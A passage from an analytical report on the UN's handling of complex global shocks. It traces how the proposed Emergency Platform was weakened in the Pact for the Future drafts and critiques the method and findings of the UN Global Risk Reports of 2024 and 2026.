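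A very large volcanic eruption might take months to qualify as a complex global shock. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days, but it mainly affected travel. An eruption on the scale of Tambora could begin as a disaster for one country and become a global shock once colder weather had reduced harvests. Whether it qualified would therefore depend on its effects across sectors, especially on food. The affected government would judge the initial disaster, and the UN's food agencies would be best placed to warn of the global shock, perhaps before the harvests failed.

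The rule on conflict would also apply to a regional nuclear exchange. The explosions could kill millions of people and still not count as a complex global shock by themselves. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a war between India and Pakistan could block enough sunlight to cause more than two billion deaths from hunger in the worst of their regional scenarios. Other researchers expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, so the scale of the famine is uncertain. Panic in financial markets and the collapse of trade might meet the definition before famine did. The Security Council would have primary responsibility for dealing with the war, but a permanent member that supported one side could veto any action. The Secretary-General could still treat the worldwide effects on food and trade as a shock, but would need governments to cooperate in the response, perhaps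 including the two at war.

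## The Emergency Platform, from proposal to the adopted text

Guterres set up temporary groups on his own initiative to deal with the price crisis of 2022 and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, because the UN had no agreed procedure for responding to a complex global shock. He had proposed one in 2021, called the Emergency Platform. It would have been a set of protocols, written in advance, for bringing together governments, international organisations, companies and experts in a crisis. The drafts of the Pact for the Future included some version of it until 13 September 2024, nine days before the summit.

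### What Guterres proposed

Guterres first proposed the platform in one paragraph of *Our Common Agenda* (reprinted in Hoffman). It would start "automatically in crises of sufficient scale and magnitude", whatever their cause. Terms of reference, still to be written, would cover the criteria for starting and stopping it, its funding and the choice of participants. He also suggested regular exercises to find gaps, and contact points in the bodies that already handle particular kinds of emergency.

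Governments discussed the idea in February and March 2022. According to the United Nations policy brief of 2023, they viewed it positively but asked who would take part, who would pay and what would trigger it. Guterres answered with the brief, which he launched on 9 March 2023 along with his proposals on future generations, as Global Issues' *Guterres bids to ‘breathe new life’ into our global future* (2023) reported.

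In the brief, Guterres argued that governments had usually reformed the international system one sector at a time, after a crisis exposed a weakness. The Indian Ocean tsunami and the Haiti earthquake led to changes in humanitarian coordination, and the 2014 Ebola outbreak to a new emergencies programme at WHO. These reforms did not prepare the UN for a shock that hit health, trade and public finances together. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes to buy and share vaccines started quickly, but distribution remained uneven and many developing countries could not get enough finance to protect people's livelihoods.

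This is a good argument for better coordination, though poor coordination was only part of the problem. Rich governments bought far more vaccine than they needed in the first months and put their own populations first. A platform could have made that choice more embarrassing but could not have prevented it.

### How a platform would have worked

Hoffman divides the procedure in the brief into assessment, consultation, activation, engagement and delivery.

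Assessment meant gathering information on the brief's four factors, from severity to the adequacy of existing mechanisms. The Secretary-General would then consult the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the authorities and agencies concerned, and the international financial institutions, but the brief gave none of them a veto.

If the Secretary-General decided to go ahead, agencies would lend him specialists from a list prepared in advance. The agencies would already have signed agreements to release these staff, so he would not have to negotiate for each person during the emergency. The specialists would form a task team, which would write a public strategy for the response and supply data and recommendations.

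Engagement meant bringing in the people who could change the course of the crisis. Besides governments and international organisations, these might include companies, charities and researchers chosen by the Secretary-General. He would ask participants for definite commitments, such as money, technical help or a change of policy. In a severe pandemic, for example, WHO would still lead the medical response, while a platform might bring health ministers together with vaccine manufacturers, shipping companies and lenders to deal with export bans, blocked deliveries and debt payments.

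During delivery, the agencies would continue their own operations. The platform would give them political support, try to remove obstacles and track participants' promises. Guterres wanted participants to accept responsibility for keeping those promises, but he proposed no penalty for breaking them.

Each platform would run for a limited period that depended on the type of shock. The Secretary-General could extend the platform at the end of that period, and would report regularly to the General Assembly while it ran.

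### The standing authority

To make this possible, Guterres asked governments to give the Secretary-General a "standing authority" to convene a platform "automatically". Because governments would have granted this authority in advance, he would not have needed a new resolution for each crisis.

The word "automatically" fits the 2021 proposal better than the 2023 one. In 2021, a crisis that met the agreed criteria would have triggered the response. By 2023, the criteria had become factors for the Secretary-General to weigh in deciding whether to respond. In practice, "automatically" could then mean little more than that he need not wait for the General Assembly.

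The authority would not have allowed the Secretary-General to give orders to governments, raise compulsory contributions or send staff into a country against its will. The brief went further with other international organisations, saying that every multilateral body that took part, including the financial institutions, "should cooperate with and report to the Secretary-General" on its share of the response. The IMF and the World Bank answer to their own boards, and their 1947 agreements with the UN recognize them as independent organisations. Guterres accepted that participating bodies would remain fully accountable to their own governing bodies, so the IMF's board would have prevailed in any disagreement with him about emergency lending.

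### The precedent of 2022

The Global Crisis Response Group on Food, Energy and Finance was the closest the UN had come to a working platform. Guterres convened it in April 2022, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine was driving up prices that the pandemic had already raised. He invited six heads of state and government to be its champions, and the Deputy Secretary-General chaired a steering committee that coordinated the UN agencies. The Group also worked with people outside government, and on food the brief lists commodity traders, an international grain council, multinational companies, associations of producers and processors, and trade unions.

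Much of the Group's work was analysis and advocacy. In its reports, the Group traced the links between food, energy and finance, including how higher interest rates left indebted governments less able to help. It also made recommendations on behalf of the most exposed countries. The General Assembly welcomed the Group and noted its first report "with appreciation".

The best-known UN achievement of that period was the Black Sea Grain Initiative, a July 2022 agreement among Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN that allowed Ukrainian grain to leave by sea. The Group's coordinator, Rebeca Grynspan, led parallel talks on Russian food and fertilizer exports. These negotiations depended on the two governments at war, and the initiative ended when Russia withdrew a year later.

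The precedent therefore supports the case for a platform less than it first appears to. It shows that a Secretary-General can assemble most of what Guterres later described, from political champions to a network of companies, without standing authority. Russia invaded on 24 February, so having that authority beforehand could have saved a few weeks at most. A trained team, signed staffing agreements and prior support from governments would have been more useful. That support would have made it harder for any government to question his right to act.

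### Objections and replies

Hoffman found wide support for the idea, with western and northern European governments the most vocal. The strongest critics were China and members of the Group of 77, but most critics wanted to change the proposal and none seemed to dismiss it entirely.

Critics feared that an Emergency Platform would duplicate existing bodies and add another layer of bureaucracy. The UN has had an Emergency Relief Coordinator for humanitarian aid since 1991, WHO coordinates the response to health emergencies, and the Secretary-General chairs a board of the heads of the UN agencies, the World Bank and the IMF. Guterres replied that a platform would leave operations to the existing bodies and concentrate on high-level politics, and that before convening one, he would consider whether an existing mechanism was enough. His reply deals fairly well with the concern about aid operations.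 It is less convincing on coordination among agency heads, who could hold an emergency meeting of their existing board, although governments and companies have no seats there.

Critics also complained that the Secretary-General needed no new authority. Article 99 of the UN Charter already lets him bring threats to peace before the Security Council, and he is free to invite governments to a meeting. Some thought that formal rules would only add hurdles and weaken his position. Others argued that if he lacked the power, governments would have to amend the Charter to give it to him. The Group of 2022 supports the first view on the law, but it doesn't show that improvising a response works as well as preparing one.

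Some developing countries insisted that a platform must not become a way to interfere in their internal affairs. In the brief, Guterres promised full respect for sovereignty and wrote that each state has the primary responsibility for helping people in its territory. But he proposed only to consult the national authorities concerned, which would not require their consent. The Pact went further by adding "national ownership and consent" to the principles that would guide any response.

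This concern persisted after the platform was dropped from the text, even though the Charter already has a rule against interference. Global Policy UN Watch's *Down to the wire* (2024) reports that the non-interference clause in Russia's unsuccessful amendment covered the whole UN system.

Guterres responded to concerns about the Security Council by saying that a platform would support the UN's main organs, give them information and help carry out their decisions. That did not settle the worry about a deadlocked Council, because a Secretary-General could still have convened a platform on the economic effects of a war.

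**An unclear trigger.** The dispute over numerical criteria reflected a worry that a Secretary-General might act quickly when a crisis hurt powerful countries and hesitate when it hurt poor ones. Guterres offered consultation as a safeguard. The brief did not give governments a formal way to request a platform, though one might have reduced this danger without requiring a numerical threshold. Hoffman also reports an argument that there should be several types of platform because financial and humanitarian crises need different tools.

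Guterres proposed a platform with no budget of its own. He planned to cover the initial costs from existing resources, then rely on borrowed staff and raise money for particular activities as needed. Critics replied that a meeting without funds would be mostly public relations. They had a point, because by Hoffman's account donors had routinely left between 35 and 45 per cent of the UN's humanitarian funding needs unmet over the previous decade. Hoffman hoped that a platform would attract new donors and make broken pledges more visible, but there was little evidence for this. Some members of the Group of 77 wanted whoever caused a shock to pay more towards the response, but the drafts of Action 54 did not include this idea. Governments that wanted little change could accept a platform because it committed them to no new spending.

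Critics warned of a "permanent emergency" that would draw attention and resources away from newer crises. They wanted a clear end date and a plan for handing work over to other bodies, since suddenly withdrawing help could itself do harm. Guterres offered a limited period and regular reports, but he let the Secretary-General extend a platform without a General Assembly vote and set no maximum length. It would have been stronger to close every platform unless the Assembly renewed it. Still, the risk was modest, because a platform could only have kept the power to convene and coordinate.

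Hoffman also points out that international law binds governments and UN bodies, but the legal responsibility of the companies that a platform would have included is much less clear. To address this, Hoffman suggested a code of conduct backed by legal commitments, which the brief did not include.

### From "convene" to "consider"

The drafts of the Pact added safeguards to address some of these objections and gradually reduced what the Secretary-General would be asked to do.

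| Version | What governments would ask of the Secretary-General | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 January 2024 | They "encourage" him to develop protocols and "convene and operationalize an Emergency Platform" | No standing body; full respect for sovereignty; no effect on the role of intergovernmental bodies |
| Rev.1, Action 49, 14 May | They "request" him to "convene and operationalize emergency platforms", and to develop protocols in consultation with governments | As above, but with respect for the Charter in place of explicit sovereignty language; a finite period for each platform |
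| Rev.2, Action 55, 17 July | They request him to develop protocols for platforms, including "criteria for triggering and phasing out" | National ownership and consent; no interference with UN agencies or the Security Council |
| Rev.3, Action 57, 27 August | They request him to present such protocols "for the consideration of Member States" | As in Rev.2, with added protection for the UN's existing coordination of humanitarian aid |
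| Rev.4, Action 56, 13 September | They request him to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN system's response | "Within existing authorities" and in consultation with governments; no duplication of existing bodies |
| Adopted Pact, Action 54(a), 22 September | The same as in Rev.4 | The same as in Rev.4 |

None of these versions included the standing authority that Guterres had asked for. In the zero draft, governments only encouraged him to convene a platform, which would have expressed political support without creating a duty. The May draft was the strongest of the six because it changed "encourage" to "request". It also replaced the single, capitalized Emergency Platform with "emergency platforms" to make clear that each crisis would have its own temporary arrangement.

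Rev.2, issued in July, was the first draft to weaken the proposal substantially, as it no longer directly requested the Secretary-General to convene a platform. It asked him to write the procedures and to make sure that convening a platform would not interfere with other bodies. This implied that he could use the procedures but did not instruct him to. Hoffman instead describes the draft's main change as a consolidation of the rules on setting up and ending platforms.

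Rev.3 turned the procedures themselves into a proposal. Hoffman took the new wording to imply that the protocols already existed. More importantly, it let governments examine them first, and presumably reject them. The same draft weakened the general description of the Secretary-General's role, from coordinating the whole multilateral system to promoting its coordination, and the Pact kept this change.

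Leendertse and Gertze, the ambassadors leading the talks, told delegations that Rev.3 was under a "silence procedure" until 3 September, meaning it would stand unless a delegation objected by then. It did not stand, and the United Nations draft of 13 September no longer included the platforms or the protocols. Hoffman, writing when Rev.3 was the latest draft, had predicted that governments would agree on some kind of coordination mechanism. UN drafts do not record which government asked for a change, so we cannot tell from them who was responsible for the deletion.

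Only the action's number and minor points of style changed between Rev.4 and the adopted text. In the heading of Action 54, governments still promise that they "will strengthen the international response", and they still undertake to uphold the Secretary-General's role in convening them during crises. But the action's one operative request has no deadline and does not require a report. By contrast, governments gave the expert group in Action 53(a) a deadline of the General Assembly's eightieth session.

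The limit to "existing authorities" did not take away any power Guterres already had. He could still convene a group like the one from 2022, and the staff lists and agreements described in the brief could probably go ahead if the agencies were willing. But governments declined to approve the platform in advance, which only they could do.

### What has followed since the summit

The Secretary-General's office took charge of Action 54(a). According to the United Nations progress page, an internal task team was in place by the end of April 2025 to explore ways of strengthening the response across the UN system. The short elements paper due that June contains definitions, a map of existing mechanisms and a strategy for engaging governments. The map could help settle the argument about duplication by showing which shocks no existing body is equipped to handle.

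In January 2026 the page still described the consultations with governments, planned for late 2025, as a future step. As of early December 2026, the UN does not appear to have published their results, the elements paper or any proposed procedure. The consultations may have taken place in private, but both completed milestones are internal.

Governments have since discussed how to carry out the Pact as a whole. Germany, Namibia and the Secretary-General's office held a briefing on this on 27 February 2026, where participants discussed how the work fits with UN80, the reform and cost-cutting programme that Guterres began in 2025 (IISD, 2026). At an informal General Assembly meeting on 14 July, participants agreed that the 2028 review was part of the "window" for turning the Pact's 56 actions into measurable results, according to IISD (2026). For Action 54(a), the obvious result would be a published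 procedure.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The request in Action 54(a) is addressed to the office of Secretary-General, so his successor will inherit it, along with whatever the task team has produced.

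## The UN Global Risk Report of 2024

In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres had also proposed that the UN publish its own report on global risks. The first edition, the *United Nations Global Risk Report 2024*, is an opinion survey in which the UN asked officials, researchers, companies and civil-society groups how likely and how harmful they thought 28 risks were, and how well prepared multilateral institutions were for them. These institutions are organisations through which governments make decisions together, such as the UN agencies and the international lenders. The central result is a list of eleven "Global Vulnerabilities", risks that respondents rated as important and thought institutions were poorly prepared for. The list does not include large-scale war or weapons of mass destruction.

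The United Nations told respondents in the questionnaire that the report would come out before the Summit of the Future. It came out on 3 July 2025, nine months after the summit, according to *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, a statement by The Independent Panel, a group that works on pandemic preparedness. Governments therefore finished negotiating the Pact without the published results, and the answers were more than a year old when the report came out.

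### Who took part

A planning unit in Guterres's office produced the report, with money from Finland, Germany, Norway, Portugal and Singapore. The National University of Singapore's risk institute led the design of the survey and analysed the answers, according to the university's *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern* (2025).

The survey ran online from February to May 2024. The UN sent personal links to people it had identified as having professional experience in risk, and asked them not to share the links. The five target groups were governments (one response each), non-governmental organisations accredited to the UN, companies in the UN Global Compact (the UN's scheme for responsible business), risk experts and academics, and UN staff. The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, from 136 countries. Most of the rejected responses were too incomplete to use, and 144 came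 from people who had not consented to take part. The UN does not report how many people it invited, so outsiders cannot calculate the response rate.

Risk experts and academics were the largest group, with 436 responses, followed by civil-society organisations with 387, businesses with 106, UN staff with 86 and governments with 83. Another 13 respondents did not fit into any single group. About 60 per cent of the sample worked for a government, the UN or an organisation with a formal link to the UN.

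The responses were spread unevenly across regions, although the UN describes the geographical spread as "fair". Europe and Northern America supplied 46 per cent of the responses but have about 14 per cent of the world's people. Central, southern, eastern and south-eastern Asia supplied 15 per cent but have more than half of the world's people. The UN mentions no weighting to correct for this, so the worldwide scores lean heavily towards European and North American opinion. The regional ranking for Oceania is based on the views of 27 people.

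### From more than 100 risks to 28

The UN has no official definition of a global risk. For the survey, it defined one as an uncertain event or condition with a "significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and ecosystems". This definition is wider than the Pact's definition of a complex global shock, because a condition can be a slow process such as the loss of species. It also has no minimum number of deaths, so it covers far more than the catastrophes that extreme-risk researchers study.

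The team drew over 100 risks from more than 40 existing risk reports. The Pardee Center for International Futures at the University of Denver then defined each risk, reviewed the research, estimated the chance that it would occur by 2050 and considered its wider effects. More than 20 specialists from UN bodies reviewed the shortlist, and two committees of senior UN officials approved the final 28. Each selected risk had to have a "non-negligible probability" of occurring. This requirement could have excluded some very unlikely but devastating events before the survey began, though the UN does not list the risks it rejected.

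Respondents could read a definition of each risk by hovering over its name. Several of these definitions make the answers hard to interpret. "Weapons of mass destruction" is defined as a list of weapons, so one person may have rated the chance of a nuclear war and another the chance that more countries will acquire such weapons. A nuclear war would also fall under "large-scale war". "Biorisks" are defined as disease outbreaks of natural, accidental or deliberate origin, so they overlap almost entirely with "new pandemic". A "space-based event" could be a solar storm or an asteroid impact, although a solar storm is far more likely. The definition of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples but does not mention systems escaping human control.

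The published report renamed one risk. Respondents rated the "erosion of State authority", meaning that governments can no longer carry out their basic functions. The report calls this "State sovereignty erosion", a phrase that in UN debates usually refers to outside interference.

### What the questionnaire measured

Each respondent rated how likely each of the 28 risks was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely"), and how severe the impact would be if it occurred, from 1 ("no impact at all") to 7 ("extremely severe"). The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. The report does not include the formula, but the scores run from 23.4 to 37.2, and two ratings of up to 7 add up to at most 14, so the analysts must have multiplied them. This makes 49 the highest possible score.

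Respondents also chose when they expected each risk to do significant harm and ranked the five risks that multilateral institutions should deal with first. The published charts omit this ranking, which would have been a direct check on the importance scores.

For the rest of the survey, each person answered questions on five risks chosen at random. They named one other risk that was most likely to cause each of the five, one that would make it worse and one that would follow from it. They then rated multilateral institutions, again from 1 to 7, on three abilities:

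- identification, meaning the ability to spot a risk before it becomes a serious threat
- reduction, meaning the ability to make it less likely
- mitigation, meaning the ability to limit the damage and ensure recovery

The preparedness score is the average of the three. Each person saw only five of the 28 risks, so the score for each risk reflects the views of about 200 people at most, compared with up to 1,111 for importance. Respondents also picked up to two forms of action that would best address each risk and up to two barriers to addressing it.

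### How respondents rated the 28 risks

Environmental risks took four of the top six places for importance.

| Rank | Risk | Importance (out of 49) | Preparedness (out of 7) | Global Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inaction on climate change | 37.2 | 4.8 | No |
| 2 | Large-scale pollution | 36.0 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 3 | Misinformation and disinformation | 35.4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 4 | Natural hazards | 35.0 | 4.4 | Yes |
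| 5 | Rise in inequalities | 34.7 | 4.6 | No |
| 6 | Decline in biodiversity | 34.6 | 4.4 | Yes |
| 7 | Geopolitical tensions | 34.5 | 4.6 | No |
| 8 | Shortages of natural resources | 34.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| 9 | Mass movement of people | 33.2 | 4.3 | Yes |
| 10 | Large-scale war | 32.6 | 4.3 | No |
| 11 | Biorisks | 32.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| 12 | New pandemic | 32.1 | 4.2 | Yes |
| 13 | Collapse of the rule of law | 32.0 | 4.5 | No |
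| 14 | Breakdown in cybersecurity | 31.7 | 3.9 | Yes |
| 15 | Global financial crisis | 31.6 | 4.6 | No |
| 16 | Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 4.2 | No |
| 17 | AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
| 18 | Proliferation of non-state actors | 30.8 | 3.9 | No |
| 19 | Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 | 4.1 | Yes |
| 20 | Collapse of social cohesion | 30.4 | 4.2 | No |
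| 21 | Widespread debt crisis | 30.2 | 4.4 | No |
| 22 | Economic fragmentation | 29.1 | 4.4 | No |
| 23 | Erosion of state sovereignty | 28.5 | 4.0 | No |
| 24 | Global economic stagnation | 27.9 | 4.5 | No |
| 25 | Supply chain collapse | 27.8 | 4.3 | No |
| 26 | Geoengineering disasters | 27.5 | 4.1 | No |
| 27 | Collapse of multilateral institutions | 26.3 | 4.6 | No |
| 28 | Space-based event | 23.4 | 3.6 | No |

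The hazards that most worry existential risk researchers ranked in the middle or lower half of the list. Weapons of mass destruction made the top ten only in North Africa and Western Asia. AI made the top ten in that region and in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and a new pandemic did in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in Sub-Saharan Africa.

Respondents thought institutions were better at identifying risks, with an average of 4.7, than at reducing or mitigating them, at 4.1 each. In the preface, Guterres concluded that the world remains "dangerously unprepared for the risks that matter most". The ratings are milder than that, since only three of the 28 risks scored below 4, the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 7.

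Respondents could choose only one period in which each risk would do significant harm to a large portion of humanity. Some 84 per cent thought misinformation and disinformation was already doing so, and the figures for inequality, geopolitical tensions and inaction on climate change were 77, 76 and 70 per cent. For the following one to seven years, AI came first with 42 per cent, ahead of a new pandemic with 41, a cybersecurity breakdown with 38, a financial crisis with 36 and large-scale war with 34. The headline of IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* treated these figures as a ranking of danger, but the 42 per cent excludes anyone who thought AI was already causing serious harm. Respondents placed space-based events furthest away, with 35 per cent expecting them between 2040 and 2050, although it is unclear why a solar storm or an asteroid would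 be more likely in that decade than in this one.

From the questions on causes and consequences, the analysts drew a network in which geopolitical tensions had the most connections. The strongest link ran from those tensions to large-scale war. The next strongest links ran from inaction on climate change and from biorisks. The network shows what respondents believe causes what, and some of its links follow from the definitions, such as the one between biorisks and a new pandemic, since a pandemic is an outbreak of disease.

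### Why biorisks are a Global Vulnerability and war is not

The UN places ten of the eleven Global Vulnerabilities in three clusters. The environmental cluster contains pollution, natural hazards, biodiversity decline and resource shortages. The societal cluster contains biorisks, a new pandemic and the mass movement of people, and the technological cluster contains cybersecurity, AI and the concentration of power through technology. Misinformation and disinformation, the clearest vulnerability, is outside these clusters. Respondents rated inaction on climate change the most important risk, but it is not among the eleven because they also gave institutions their highest preparedness score for it.

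The absence of large-scale war is harder to understand. War scored 32.6 for importance and biorisks 32.3, and both scored 4.3 for preparedness. On these figures, war has at least as strong a case for inclusion as biorisks.

The UN's only rule for identifying Global Vulnerabilities is a note under a chart, which describes them as "a product of the scores on risk importance and risk preparedness". A shaded area on the chart marks the risks that qualify, but there are no numerical limits. "Product" may just mean "result". If it means multiplication, the preparedness scale has to be reversed first, because otherwise better preparation would raise a risk's vulnerability score. The simplest way is to subtract the preparedness score from 8, so that 7 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 7. The calculation below instead subtracts the average of the three published ratings, to keep small differences that are lost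 in the rounded preparedness score.

| Risk | Importance | Identification, reduction, mitigation | 8 minus their average | Product | Global Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state actors | 30.8 | 4.4, 3.7, 3.7 | 4.07 | 125.3 | No |
| Biorisks | 32.3 | 4.5, 4.1, 4.2 | 3.73 | 120.6 | Yes |
| Power concentration | 30.8 | 4.4, 3.9, 4.0 | 3.90 | 120.1 | Yes |
| Mass movement of people | 33.2 | 5.0, 4.0, 4.2 | 3.60 | 119.5 | Yes |
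| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 5.0, 4.1, 4.0 | 3.63 | 118.4 | No |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 4.8, 4.1, 3.8 | 3.77 | 117.1 | No |

Applied to all 28 risks, this formula puts the eleven Global Vulnerabilities and the proliferation of non-state actors in the top twelve places, with war thirteenth. It may well explain why biorisks are on the list and war is not. Respondents thought institutions were better at seeing a war coming than at spotting an outbreak (5.0 against 4.5), and that difference was just enough to keep war off the list. But war missed the list by only about one point, and because the published ratings are rounded, any of these products could be off by about a point and a half.

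The rule does not explain why the UN left out non-state actors, a category that includes terrorist and criminal groups. They tied with power concentration on importance, and respondents thought institutions were less prepared for them. Any rule based on high importance and low preparedness should therefore rank them above power concentration. The UN gives no reason for the omission.

The result also depends on averaging the three abilities. Governments have known about nuclear weapons since 1945, so a good score for identification matters little if institutions could do almost nothing after a nuclear war. Weapons of mass destruction scored 3.8 on mitigation, among the five lowest scores. If the same formula used only the mitigation ratings, war and weapons of mass destruction would be among the top eleven, while biorisks, a new pandemic and AI would drop out.

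This matters because the UN presents the list as a guide to priorities for international cooperation. Nuclear war is the only hazard the Pact calls existential, yet the two categories that cover it are missing from the list because of small differences in a calculation that the UN has not fully published.

### Barriers to action and the four scenarios

Respondents chose weak governance or coordination as a barrier most often, with 1,568 mentions across all the risks, followed by lack of political consensus (1,388) and lack of trust and accountability (1,026). Inadequate funding ranked only seventh, with 640. The main barrier for war and geopolitical tensions was lack of consensus, while for misinformation, respondents pointed to poor data, accountability and communication.

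Respondents' preferred remedy was joint action by several governments, which received 2,802 mentions against 1,577 for the next option. They may be right, since most of these risks cross borders. But most respondents worked for governments, the UN or organisations linked to it, and people who had given up on multilateral cooperation were less likely to be invited.

The report ends with four scenarios set between now and 2050. The UN Futures Lab, the UN's in-house foresight unit, built them from the survey results and a computer model from the University of Denver. Each scenario combines one Global Vulnerability with a different level of international cooperation.

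In **Breakdown**, governments abandon their climate commitments. Major ice shelves collapse, and the sea floods coastal cities and makes several small island states uninhabitable. Droughts and floods ruin harvests, many people flee, and cooperation between countries eventually ends.

**Status quo** begins with a campaign of fake videos showing a country preparing for war against an ally. Countries cut their digital networks off from each other and spend heavily on data centres, which use more fossil fuel and rare minerals. In **Progress**, governments share vaccines and protective equipment during a new pandemic and contain the damage, although richer countries still gain most from the new medical technology. **Breakthrough** starts with a cyber failure that cuts off billions of people. Governments and companies fix it within hours, and their success leads to cooperation on AI, energy and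 health.

The scenarios are meant to show what better cooperation could achieve, but they cannot isolate its effect because each involves a different hazard. The least cooperative world faces collapsing ice shelves, while the most cooperative faces a network failure. A fairer test would have exposed all four worlds to the same pandemic. None of the scenarios includes a nuclear war, because the leading hazard in each comes from the list of vulnerabilities.

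### What ratings of this kind can show

The UN defends its use of perceptions by arguing that they affect which risks people act on. That is reasonable for an organisation whose members set priorities by negotiation. Many respondents also work with multilateral institutions, so their low opinion of the UN's readiness for cyberattacks is useful. The survey is much weaker evidence of how large the risks are, because the UN told participants that they needed no specialised knowledge of any particular risk and gave an economist's rating of engineered pandemics the same weight as a virologist's.

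Many of the gaps between scores are also too small to interpret. The UN publishes no margins of error, but if individual preparedness ratings typically differed from the average by 1.5 points, a score based on 200 people would have a margin of about 0.2 either way. Seventeen of the 28 risks have scores within 0.2 of the overall average of 4.3. On importance, only 0.6 of a point separates war in tenth place from the collapse of the rule of law in thirteenth, and weapons of mass destruction are 0.1 ahead of AI. Even these margins assume a random sample, which the survey did not have.

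The scales have a deeper problem with extreme risks. Suppose one hazard has a nine-in-ten chance of killing 10 million people by 2050, and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 4 billion. The expected number of deaths is 9 million for the first and 40 million for the second. A respondent might sensibly rate the first 7 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and the second 1 and 7. Their importance scores would be 35 and 7, so the hazard with fewer expected deaths would look five times as important. The severity scale also stops at "extremely severe", so the death of a tenth of humanity and human extinction would both receive a 7. On the likelihood scale, a one-in-a-hundred chance and a one-in-a-million chance could both count as "extremely unlikely".

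Averaging also hides disagreement. Suppose everyone rates a disaster 7 for severity, but half the respondents think it almost certain (7 for likelihood) and the other half think it almost impossible (1). Its average importance is 28, the same as for a disaster that everyone rates 4 for likelihood and 7 for severity. In the first case, half the sample is badly wrong about a possible catastrophe, and it would be useful to know which half. The UN publishes no figures on how widely opinions varied.

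The UN itself does not always take the ratings at face value. The website for the *UN Global Risk Report* describes space-based events and pandemics as "overlooked" because they rarely reached the top ten. That may be true, but calling a risk overlooked requires other evidence of how dangerous it is.

### The World Economic Forum's survey

The best-known survey of this type comes from the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation that holds the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. Its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the 21st edition, used answers from more than 1,300 experts. The UN and the Forum each choose their own respondents. IFLScience's *These Are The Biggest Threats Facing The World In 2025* pointed out that people need a connection to the Forum to take part in its survey, and much the same is true of the UN's.

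The World Economic Forum asks respondents how severe each risk is likely to be over one, two and ten years, while the UN survey looks ahead to 2050. The Forum also asks which approaches could best reduce risks, from insurance to global treaties, but does not ask respondents to rate how ready multilateral institutions are for each risk. The UN survey's main additions are these ratings and the official responses from 83 governments.

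The shorter horizon makes the Forum's results more sensitive to the news. The World Economic Forum reported that, when asked about 2026, 18 per cent of its respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation (the use of trade and finance as weapons) and 14 per cent chose armed conflict between or within states. The Forum also publishes its results much faster. It collected answers for its 2025 edition in September and October 2024 and published them in January 2025, whereas the UN took more than a year.

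### Guterres's promises and the 2026 edition

At the end of the 2024 report, Guterres pledged to set up a task team on misinformation and disinformation immediately, publish a second report by December 2026, and "finalize standard operating procedures" for complex global shocks by December 2025, in line with Action 54 of the Pact. The pledge on procedures went further than the Pact's request to "consider approaches", but its deadline passed without any sign of published procedures.

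The second report came out on 15 September 2026, ahead of its deadline. The United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries on 28 risks. Respondents still rated inaction on climate change as the most important risk, but political risks had become more central, and concern about AI and the concentration of power had risen sharply.

The largest change was in attitudes to war. According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News story, large-scale war climbed 16 places "up the rankings". Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) places the rise in imminence, or how soon people expect the harm. It cannot have been in importance, where war already ranked tenth in 2024. Some 36 per cent expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76 per cent within seven years. These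 figures are not comparable with the 34 per cent of 2024, which left out everyone who thought the harm had already begun.

War was also the only risk to rank in the top six on all four of the survey's measures: importance, imminence, connections with other risks and lack of preparedness. Two years earlier, in 2024, it had ranked near the middle on preparedness and narrowly missed the description of a Global Vulnerability, which it would now easily meet. Weapons of mass destruction entered the top ten in Central and Southern Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania. Respondents thought the multilateral system was least prepared for technological risks. Xinhua reports that AI ranked 24th out of 28 for preparedness, cybersecurity 26th and geoengineering 27th.

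Biorisks and new pandemics fell further in importance than any other risks, dropping out of the top ten in every region. This is probably because memories of COVID-19 are fading while wars fill the news, since nothing suggests that the danger itself has shrunk so much in two years. The 2026 report gives a similar warning about the environmental risks that slipped down the list, which it suggests have become less visible rather than less dangerous. It adds that risks which attract less attention often lose funding too.

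## Strategic foresight and the UN Futures Lab

Respondents to the Global Risk Report could rate only the 28 risks on the UN's list, and their answers shifted with the news. Strategic foresight is an attempt to look beyond listed risks and current news. People who practise it describe several possible futures and use them to find weaknesses in current plans. *Strategic Foresight Project in a Nutshell*, by UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab, defines foresight as a structured, collaborative way of exploring futures to prepare for change and influence it. The lab assumes that nobody can know the future.

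### How foresight differs from forecasting, risk assessment and early warning

Suppose a health ministry is worried about bird flu. A forecaster would estimate the chance that the virus starts a pandemic within five years, say 5 per cent. A risk assessor would combine that chance with the likely harm and compare the result with the risk from other hazards, such as floods. An early warning team would watch poultry farms and hospitals for the first human cases. A foresight team would ask how the ministry would cope in several versions of 2040, perhaps one where small laboratories can build new viruses and another where foreign suppliers have stopped exporting medicines.

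It is hard to tell whether a foresight exercise was any good, because its scenarios usually carry no probabilities and the real future will not match any of them exactly. By contrast, forecasts can be scored by checking, for example, whether events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. But working without probabilities lets foresight deal with hazards that have no past record, which include most existential risks.

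### From horizon scanning to a tested policy

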